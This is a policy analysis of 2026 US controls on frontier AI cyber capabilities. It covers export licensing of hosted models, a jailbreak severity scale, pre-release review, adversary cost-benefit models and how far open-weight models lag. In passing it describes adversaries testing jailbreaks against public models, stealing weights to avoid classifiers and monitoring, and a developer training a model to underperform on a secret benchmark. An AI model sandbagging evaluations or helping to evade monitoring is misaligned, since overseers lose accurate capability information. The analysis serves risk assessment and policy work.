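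An interagency review might have helped even if the law didn't demand one. Intelligence analysts could have judged whether a foreign service was likely to use the jailbreak, while technical staff compared Fable 5 with other models. Reviewers with security clearances could have read any classified evidence without making it public. The Amazon report wasn't secret intelligence about an adversary, and Anthropic went through it with the government over the following two weeks. Officials could have withheld their sources on Chinese or Russian plans and still explained why they thought this jailbreak was dangerous.

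### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used a rule that lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review, the section he cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. His order covered everyone who wasn't an American citizen or lawful resident, so the licence requirement applied to a British hospital's security team as well as to Russian military hackers.

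This may explain why the letter named military intelligence at all. An official who relies on that section has to claim the kind of danger it covers, so the letter may not be a reliable summary of what intelligence analysts had found.

American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*), but only if the technology is "released" to the person. Someone who downloads a model's weights probably receives the technology, whereas a user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

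The department could argue that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has complained. Harvard Law Review disputes this because the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar objection to the department's position in a lawsuit on 23 June.

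### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to say how bad the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

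- *Capability gain.* How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- *Breadth.* How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- *Ease of weaponisation.* How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- *Discoverability.* How easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

They add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise it, for example if one output reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

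Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would be severe, but one that produced the same output today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

By this standard, the Amazon finding would probably have been rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were fair. The scale is therefore convenient for the company that drafted it, but that doesn't make it wrong. A government could use it too, and officials who disagreed with Anthropic would at least have to say which of the four scores they thought was too low.

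The moving baseline is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw a model this week, but less suitable for tracking danger over several years, because small gains can add up unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem with open-weight releases.

The scale also gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. That suits an assessment of state hackers but may be less suitable for novices, because they gain more from ordinary help and there are far more of them. The breadth and ease scores compensate only partly, because neither measures how many people are likely to use the technique.

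### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to take a gentler approach. It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The results determine whether a model counts as a *covered frontier model*, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

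The order also sets up a voluntary framework for developers to discuss a model's classification with the government, give agencies limited access before release, and work with them to select trusted partners for early access. The pre-release review lasts up to 30 days. A leaked draft had allowed 90, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. For defence, the order tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily find flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate patches. This could ease the shortage of people to fix flaws that Glasswing exposed.

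The order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have authorised one anyway, because the president would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

Formally, a developer can decline the review, but after 12 June developers knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market with a letter. Lutnick relied on export law, not the order, so the order's promise that no licence was necessary did not protect Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested on 16 June that the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

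### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 26 June, OpenAI said it had shown government officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before launch and, "at their request", was releasing it first to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements and cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

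It is less clear how much control the government had over the partner list. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. If the government did approve them, officials were choosing who could use the model, which OpenAI does itself in its Daybreak programme.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion, although it accepted that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it too. OpenAI agreed to the request, and nobody has shown that officials threatened the company. But the request came two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to shut down its best models,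 so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

A 12-day delay could give officials time to test safeguards and let a few defenders use the model first. It would be easier to judge whether the delay was worthwhile if the government had said which adversary it was worried about or what it found.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration showed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked the White House to release it.

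Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks could show adversaries which attacks American agencies fear most, or which weaknesses those agencies know about. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to perform badly on them to avoid coverage. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish which kinds of model they cover, how long the review takes, who makes the decision and how to challenge it.

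*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what was still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces aren't independent support for the claim that the framework works as a licence.

A secret framework benefits large companies that have read it, because they can run the right tests early and allow time for the review when they set a launch date. A small developer may not know whether the framework covers its model until an official calls. This matters especially for open-weight models, because an objection after release comes too late. However, few small developers build models near the frontier, so the framework may rarely apply to them, and publishing the criteria would let them check.

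The American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill, would make review mandatory. A statute could supply the legal authority that Just Security found missing from the executive order, and give developers a clearer rule to challenge in court. The drawback is that developers couldn't decline a review they considered pointless. This may change little in practice, because after June few developers would feel free to decline anyway.

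A mandatory system would be an improvement only if its rules limited officials as well as developers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Under such rules, Lutnick could still have acted quickly in June, but he would have had to produce his evidence soon afterwards.

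### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government had tried to keep software from foreign adversaries before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, because intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only if they used short keys, typically 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so there are 2⁸⁸ times as many possible 128-bit keys as 40-bit ones.

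The assessment was right that strong encryption defeats eavesdroppers, but less realistic about how easily others could find substitutes. The mathematics was public, foreign programmers could write their own software, and supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally. In 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, which Lutnick used thirty years later. In 2000 the government substantially relaxed its controls on encryption.

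The weak export-grade encryption remained in some products long afterwards. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers and websites to fall back on it and then break it, so a restriction aimed at foreign adversaries had left ordinary users less secure.

The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that writes exploits can directly help an attacker. A developer can also cut off access to a hosted model, but nobody could remove PGP from a foreign computer. The precedent is therefore more relevant to open-weight models than to Fable 5.

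### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint assessment. It said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't identify the affected systems. The agencies had consulted the companies in reaching their view, and expected the capabilities to spread, including to cybercriminals and American adversaries.

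One likely source of the concern was research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. An unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. These problems underlie *lattice cryptography*, the basis for several new methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had shared the work with outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods.

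It isn't certain that the agencies meant this research. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA referred to several companies and left its lattice-based standards unchanged. The agencies were also talking about cryptography in current use, while Anthropic's work concerned the newer methods that organisations are adopting to replace it. There may have been other discoveries that no company has published. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

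On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents the two statements as a disagreement, but also quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who says they answer different questions. He is probably right, because a threat that isn't "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread in ten years.

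The delayed threat matters because adversaries can collect encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a ministry needs its files to stay secret for 20 years and will take five years to replace its encryption. Files it sends just before the replacement is finished must stay unreadable until 25 years from now. If somebody learns to break the old method 15 years from now, an adversary that saved the traffic can read all of them while they are still sensitive. The ministry should therefore start replacing its encryption now, even though nobody can break it yet.

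The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Outsiders can't check the intelligence behind that claim, but a ministry doesn't need much of it to justify an upgrade it would have to make for quantum computers anyway. The joint assessment's reassurance is harder to act on. Cryptographers can examine the results Anthropic published, but a bank that wants to know whether the other discoveries affect its own systems has to rely on the agencies and the companies that advised them.

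## What adversaries, developers and governments each stand to gain

A bank that can't check a threat assessment can at least consider what its writers gain from it. Developers earn money from releases and sometimes benefit from restrictions, while officials have careers and budgets to protect. Adversaries' interests determine which of the attacks available to them they attempt.

### Attacks that don't pay

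Almost every internet user has some careless habit, but most are not robbed in any given year. The common saying among security engineers that a system is only as strong as its weakest link doesn't fully explain this. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain that a criminal who attacks a million people at once has to make a profit on the whole million, not only on the few who are easy to rob. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

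Suppose finding out the name of one person's dog costs a criminal $1 of labour, the name opens one account in 1,000, and each opened account yields $200. The criminal then takes in an average of 20 cents per person and loses 80 cents. The attack is feasible, and a few victims would be very profitable, but nobody could make a living from it.

The same reasoning applies to attacks that criminals tailor to each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that these attacks are profitable only when a few people have much more to steal than everyone else and the criminal can see who they are. Most people never face such an attack, even if their defences are poor.

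A misuse scenario that shows only that an attack is feasible can therefore greatly overstate how often criminals would attempt it. But a model can make an unprofitable attack profitable by doing the labour. If a model could find out a dog's name for 5 cents, the criminal would make 15 cents per person, or $150,000 from a million people, even though the name still opened only one account in 1,000. A developer that tests only whether its model raises the chance of success would miss this effect. Once the cost had fallen so far, a long history of nobody attempting the attack would also be weak evidence that nobody will.

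### Why terrorists prefer guns and bombs

Terrorists have limited people and money, and they want their attacks to work. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) randomly sampled 5,000 incidents from a database of about 22,000 terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2005. Explosives and firearms dominated, and unconventional weapons were rare. Even among fire attacks, thrown firebombs outnumbered more sophisticated devices by almost nine to one.

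The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* argues that terrorists have mostly chosen familiar weapons with modest effects rather than risk an exotic weapon failing. When they innovate, they tend to adapt an existing tactic, as the September 11 hijackers did when they used airliners as missiles.

A group's goals and size also affect its choice of weapon. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) studied more than 350 groups to explain why some rely more on guns and others on bombs. Using a gun exposes the attacker to more danger, so a group with few recruits has reason to avoid it. But guns are more precise, and a group that wants to keep order in a territory needs them. Militias and groups with international aims were exceptions to this pattern. The second exception makes the pattern harder to apply in threat assessments, because many catastrophe scenarios involve such groups.

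These studies suggest that terrorists are more likely to use AI to improve a familiar weapon than to attempt a new kind. The former Boko Haram members' accounts of using AI are consistent with this. A model might explain how to make an unfamiliar weapon, but a group would still have to trust the explanation and might have no safe way to check it.

The record is a better guide to terrorists' usual behaviour than to their worst attack. Jackson and Frelinger's sample counts a thrown firebomb and a mass killing as one incident each, and could easily have missed a single exceptional attack. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* also describes how armed groups adopt consumer technology. A group's first attempts with a new technology usually go badly, but the companies that sell it keep improving it, so later attempts may work better. AI companies improve their models every few months, so an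 early failure is weak evidence about the next attempt. Terrorists who prefer reliable methods would also favour an AI-assisted method once it had become reliable.

### What states want

A criminal usually wants money soon, while a state may want to read a foreign ministry's messages for ten years. The state can do that only if nobody notices, so it may value secrecy more than any single message.

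Secrecy also gives a state a reason to stockpile capabilities. Suppose each use of a secret software flaw has a 20% chance of exposing it, after which the software's developer fixes it. The state would get five uses on average, so it will save the flaw for important targets. A criminal with the same flaw might instead use it against thousands of companies in a weekend. Investigators are therefore more likely to see what criminals can do than what states can.

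An adversary that uses a hosted model risks revealing its plans, because the developer can read its requests. A cautious state might prefer to run a weaker model on its own computers, although GTG-1002 apparently thought Claude's help was worth the risk.

A state can also steal the model's weights, which would let it run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Better computer security might prevent the theft, but vetting customers more carefully would not.

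### Choosing between two models

An adversary who can choose between models will compare what each one offers. In the following example, a successful attack is worth 100 to the adversary. The drawbacks of using a model include the work of getting past its safeguards and the risk of getting caught.

| | Chance of success | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 0.3 | 20 | 10 |
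| Open-weight model | 0.2 | 2 | 18 |

The adversary chooses the open-weight model, even though it is less capable. If the restricted model's developer doubles the cost of misusing it to 40, nothing changes, because this adversary wasn't using that model anyway.

Removing the developer's safeguards could still increase the risk. If the cost of misusing its model fell below 12, the net gain would exceed 18 and the adversary would switch to that model, raising the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3. The availability of the open-weight model is a good argument against adding more safeguards, but not against keeping the existing ones.

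If the open-weight model gives only a 0.02 chance of success, the adversary's expected net gain from using it is zero. The adversary now prefers the restricted model, which still offers an expected net gain of 10. Raising the cost of misusing the restricted model above 30 makes that attack unprofitable too, which deters the adversary.

In an intermediate case, the open-weight model has a 0.1 chance of success and offers a net gain of 8. The adversary starts with the restricted model but switches to the open-weight one if the restricted model's cost rises above 22. The attack still happens, but it succeeds a third as often. Criminals in Britain switched in a similar way when banks made cash cards more secure. They kept cloning the cards but withdrew the money from foreign machines that lacked the new protections.

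The result also depends on how much the adversary values success. For a state that values it at 1,000, the original restricted model offers a net gain of 280 and the open-weight model 198. The state would prefer the restricted model until the cost of using it rose above 102. A safeguard that deters a criminal may therefore have little effect on a state.

Stealing the restricted model makes sense only for an adversary planning several attacks. Suppose that the theft costs 50 and using the stolen copy costs 1 per attack. At the original value of 100, each attack with the stolen copy yields 29, compared with 18 from the open-weight model. The extra 11 per attack covers the cost of the theft by the fifth attack, so an intelligence service planning dozens of attacks might steal the model, while a gang planning only one would not.

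Real adversaries don't know these numbers precisely, and someone driven by a grievance may hardly consider the cost. But the example shows why a developer can't predict what a restriction will do by studying only its own model.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The expected-harm calculation used earlier for misuse scenarios treats an adversary's choices as fixed probabilities. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used a similar formula for terrorism:

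risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage a successful attack does.

Estimating risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works well for floods, because the chance of high water doesn't depend on how weak the levees are. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's models of natural hazards were close to the state of the art. The Council, which advised the US government on science, thought the three factors were a sensible way to break down terrorism risk, but that their product was "not an adequate calculation tool". Terrorists look for places where vulnerability and consequence are high, so protecting one target changes the probability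 of an attack on another. An analyst can allow for some of these connections by estimating each factor given the others, but the Council concluded that this still doesn't properly capture how a choice that affects one factor changes the rest.

Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a threat assessment can become wrong because an attacker learns what it predicts. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. A different attacker might choose whichever attack the experts think would work best. The ranking would then be correct even if the experts had produced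 it at random.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which reduces the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst using fixed probabilities would expect the attacker to choose B and so protect only against B.

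But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. These are the expected deaths on Brown and Cox's assumptions, if the attacker chooses A whenever he learns that both would succeed:

| What the attacker can find out first | Protect against B only | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
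| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, light protection against both threats is safer because the worst case is much less bad. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences this way. For AI, this would mean giving more weight to measures that help against several kinds of adversary and less to guesses about which one will strike. Adversaries can research a public model's defences by trying jailbreaks before they commit to an attack, and they may lose little more than an account if an attempt fails.

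Brown and Cox also say that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both attacks, because only then might he decide not to attack. The chance of an attempt does fall, from 100% to 72%. But every attempt then succeeds, so without extra protection the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent a record of attacks by elite and ordinary members of a group:

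| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because most of the elite attackers chose it. Someone who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against type A, and if that drove the elite attackers to type B, they would succeed more often than before. A developer could make the same mistake with its misuse records if skilled adversaries mostly asked for one kind of help and novices for another.

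### The defenders' replies

The dispute had begun with the department's assessment of bioterrorism. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, unnecessarily complicated models and problems with how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults, and argued that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be an output of the analysis rather than an input.

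DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said it had not affected the results. It also objected to the alternative models in the Council's draft, which assumed that terrorists would know how to cause the most damage. A biological attack involves many complicated steps, and even the US government couldn't always predict the consequences. The department argued that a realistic model would use what terrorists *expect* to happen.

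This is a good objection to a model of an all-knowing terrorist, and equally to a misuse scenario in which every adversary immediately recognises an AI model's best answer. But it doesn't justify the fixed probabilities. In a later exchange, Barry Ezell, who had helped prepare the department's reply, said analysts obviously considered what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. The objection and this answer can both be true, because a terrorist may know which of his own members are competent yet have little idea how many people an attack would kill.

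Ezell also objected that Brown and Cox's toy examples didn't show that their methods would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox replied that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, and their examples show that the formula can produce bad recommendations, but not how often it does so in practice or that a more elaborate model would do better. A game-theoretic model has to include the adversary's aims and knowledge, which an analyst may also have to guess.

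### What a developer gains by releasing

Developers rarely bear all the harm their models help cause. Suppose a release would earn the developer 200 and benefit society by 400, including the developer's 200. The expected harm from misuse is 500, and the developer bears a tenth of it through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. The developer would then expect to gain 150 from a release that is expected to leave society 100 worse off.

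| | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Society | 400 | 500 | −100 |

The developer gains from releasing the model even though society loses. The developer may have assessed the threat perfectly and hidden nothing. A more accurate estimate of the harm wouldn't change its decision unless the developer also bore more of that harm.

Making the developer pay for all the harm would create the opposite problem. If the expected harm were only 300, society would gain 100 from the release, but the developer would lose 100 and withhold the model. The developer receives half the benefits in this example, so its interests would match society's if it also paid for half the harm. It would then lose 50 by releasing the more dangerous model and gain 50 by releasing the safer one.

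Brown and Cox describe a similar problem with terrorism insurance. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government protected owners of private infrastructure against losses from terrorism. Brown and Cox argue that this gave owners less reason to make their systems resilient, and so may have left terrorists with more attractive targets. They don't measure the effect. The argument applies to AI developers if other people bear most of the losses from misuse.

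Some decisions are consistent with a bias towards release. OpenAI's looser rules of 2025 and Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause both made it easier to sell strong models in a competitive market. But a company that honestly believed its safeguards had improved, or that pausing alone would achieve nothing, might have done the same. The clauses that relax a company's rules when a competitor releases first are just as hard to interpret.

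### What a developer gains by restricting

A developer can also gain from exaggerating a danger. A restriction can make a model seem powerful and its maker responsible, and it can please officials. It also frees scarce computing capacity for other work. If the restriction becomes a legal requirement, it may burden smaller rivals more. A vetting system that costs $20 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company earning $2 billion, but 40% of the revenue of one earning $50 million.

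Now suppose a release would again earn the developer 200 and benefit society by 400, but the expected harm is only 50. The developer bears 5 of that harm, so it would make 195 from the release. If it restricted the model instead, its partners would pay it 80, it would save 60 in computing, and it would gain 65 from its reputation and goodwill in government. That comes to 205, so it restricts the model.

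Society would have gained 350 from the release. Under the restriction, it gets perhaps 150 from the partners' use of the model and 60 from the computing freed for other work. The saved computing benefits society, but much of the developer's gain in reputation may come at rivals' expense. In this example, society loses 140 because the developer was too cautious.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motive for restricting a model. Anthropic lost two months of general sales, but it gained publicity and didn't have to serve an expensive new model to the public. A company concerned only about safety might have made the same decision, but so might a company that was short of computing capacity and found a respectable reason to limit demand.

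The two motives can be partly distinguished by when the developer relaxes the restriction. If the main reason is danger, it should do so when it has better safeguards or adversaries have an equally good substitute, and if the main reason is computing capacity, when it has more chips. Anthropic released a public model of the same class in June 2026, once it could block dangerous cyber work, which fits the safety explanation. But to rule out the capacity explanation, outsiders would need to know how much spare capacity the company had in April and June.

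The reputational gain isn't reliable either. Anthropic's caution in April didn't stop the Commerce Department from putting export controls on its next models in June.

### What officials gain

An official deciding whether to permit a release has reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires. If an attack follows, people can see it and demand to know who allowed it, but they rarely notice when blocking a model delays the discovery of a medicine.

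For example, suppose a release would bring society benefits worth 100 but has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that does 500 in damage. The expected harm is 50, so society gains 50 on balance. But if the official gets a tenth of the credit for the benefits and all the blame for an attack, he expects to gain 10 and lose 50. He would permit the release only if the chance of an attack were below 2%, while society would benefit at any chance below 20%.

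The National Research Council reported in 2010 that the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis was weighted heavily towards terrorism, although the department was also responsible for natural disasters and pandemics. This may reflect a fear of blame. However, Congress founded the department in response to a terrorist attack, so its staff could reasonably have thought terrorism was their main job.

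The hurried controls on Fable 5 are also consistent with a fear of blame, but officials with secret evidence of a serious threat might have acted the same way.

Officials also sometimes have reasons to underestimate a threat, so governments are not necessarily more cautious than companies. Officials may want credit for economic growth or for keeping ahead of China. The June 2026 executive order, which kept reviews voluntary and short, may partly reflect such motives.

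Agencies may gain money from a high estimate, which gives them a reason to inflate it. According to Brown and Cox, organisations that compete for DHS funds often have junior staff make up numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence. Brown and Cox give no figures on how often this happens.

FEMA, the department's disaster agency, reduced its dependence on such estimates by cutting the weight given to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 for some grants, the National Research Council reports. Its stated reason was uncertainty about future attacks, not dishonesty in the estimates. The change also halves the effect of an exaggerated threat score, but it makes a correct warning count for less too.

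### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can find mistakes that a developer or agency has missed or would prefer to ignore. The National Research Council repeatedly recommended that experts from outside the department review its models. But the Council's own reviews show that reviewers can be right and have little effect if the organisation can carry on as before. The department answered the 2008 report with a long rebuttal and a survey of experts, and two years later the Council was still calling for a "much deeper change" in the bioterrorism model.

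AI evaluations have the same limit. In the example of the harmful release, a perfect evaluation would show an expected harm of 500, but the developer would still make 150 by releasing the model. The evaluation helps only if it changes the developer's payoff or somebody else can act on it. Customers might refuse to buy the model, an insurer might raise its premium, or a regulator might stop the release.

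Evaluators have interests as well. DHS noted that the chairman of the 2008 committee had been presenting his own decision model at national conferences as the best solution for bioterrorism, and the draft report offered that model as the alternative to the department's. Brown had served on the same committee. On the other side, Ezell helped survey the experts for the department, then co-wrote an article with Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment, defending the department's approach. None of this shows that anyone was insincere, but it does mean that there are fewer independent opinions than documents.

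A non-profit that raises money to study catastrophic risk may benefit from alarming results, while a consultant who wants another contract may benefit from reassuring ones. Publishing the methods helps critics check the work. It also helps if the developer doesn't choose its own evaluator or control the evaluator's pay.

### Predictions on the record

The National Research Council recommended that the department write down its experts' assumptions about adversaries' intent and capability, test them and track how reliable they proved. It also recommended recording dissenting views and whether the experts disagreed because they had different information or made different assumptions.

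When a developer announces a restriction, it could publish how much misuse it expects without the restriction, how soon it expects rivals to have the same ability, and what evidence would persuade it to lift the restriction. Over several releases, outsiders could see whether its errors usually favoured its own business. One wrong prediction wouldn't reveal much, but a developer that made ten errors in its own favour would lose credibility.

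These predictions need careful scoring because major attacks are rare. If an attack happens one year in twenty, someone who predicts every January that nothing will happen will be right 95% of the time but will miss every attack. Brown and Cox describe this problem in a US military system for predicting international crises. Simple models came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision by assuming that existing conflicts would continue, but missed every new conflict. A useful forecaster has to do better than simple rules like these.

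Predictions about adversaries are also hard to judge because people react to them. If a warning persuades hospitals to fix a flaw and no attack follows, the warning may still have been correct and useful. Predictions about what models can do are easier to judge, because defenders can't make an open-weight model less capable by preparing for it. But these predictions reveal less about adversaries' intent, which is often the weakest part of an assessment.

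### Separating assessors from sellers

A developer can also keep the people who assess danger apart from those who depend on sales. At Meta and Anthropic, senior executives take part in the final judgement and can stop a release, but they are also responsible for the company's income. A separate team could report to the board and publish its estimate before the executives decide. The executives could still overrule the team, but they would have to say why.

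The National Research Council's 2010 review is an example of stricter separation. According to the Council, one committee member left when she began research supported by the department. Another resigned about two months before he started work in the department's risk office, to avoid a possible conflict of interest. An AI company would find this harder to copy, because many of its staff, including those who test its models, own shares in it. It could leave shares out of assessors' pay, but it might then struggle to recruit them.

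Separation can also make an assessment too cautious. A safety team that gets the blame for every attack and no credit for useful releases has the same incentives as the official in the earlier example. One answer is to have the team estimate the danger without deciding how much is acceptable. Someone else can estimate the benefits, and the board can compare the two. The board still answers to the company, so this arrangement corrects biased estimates better than it corrects the incentive to release a model when outsiders will bear most of the harm.

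## How long a restriction keeps a capability from adversaries

A restriction on one model doesn't stop other developers from building similar ones. Eventually, one of them will probably publish an equivalent that anyone can download, as happened with GPT-2 after six months. A restriction therefore usually delays adversaries' access, and its value depends on the length of the delay and what defenders do in the meantime.

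### How far open-weight models trail

Analysts usually measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by testing an open-weight model, finding an earlier closed model with similar scores, and counting the months between their releases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this for general ability using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was about three months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

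A single model's lag is much less certain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which came out the same week as Kimi K2.6.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the best closed models at four to seven months. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a longer test, an attack through a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which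 was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model at release, so the seven-month upper figure applies only to GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Newer estimates cover GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also assessed several Chinese models. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3.

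| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 on average |
| CAISI (2026), May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

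The last two rows differ by two or three months for the same model, so the choice of tests matters a good deal. The lag can disappear on narrow tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November trial in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in some web applications, more than any of the five closed models tested. The gap is much wider on attacks with many dependent steps. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 such scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

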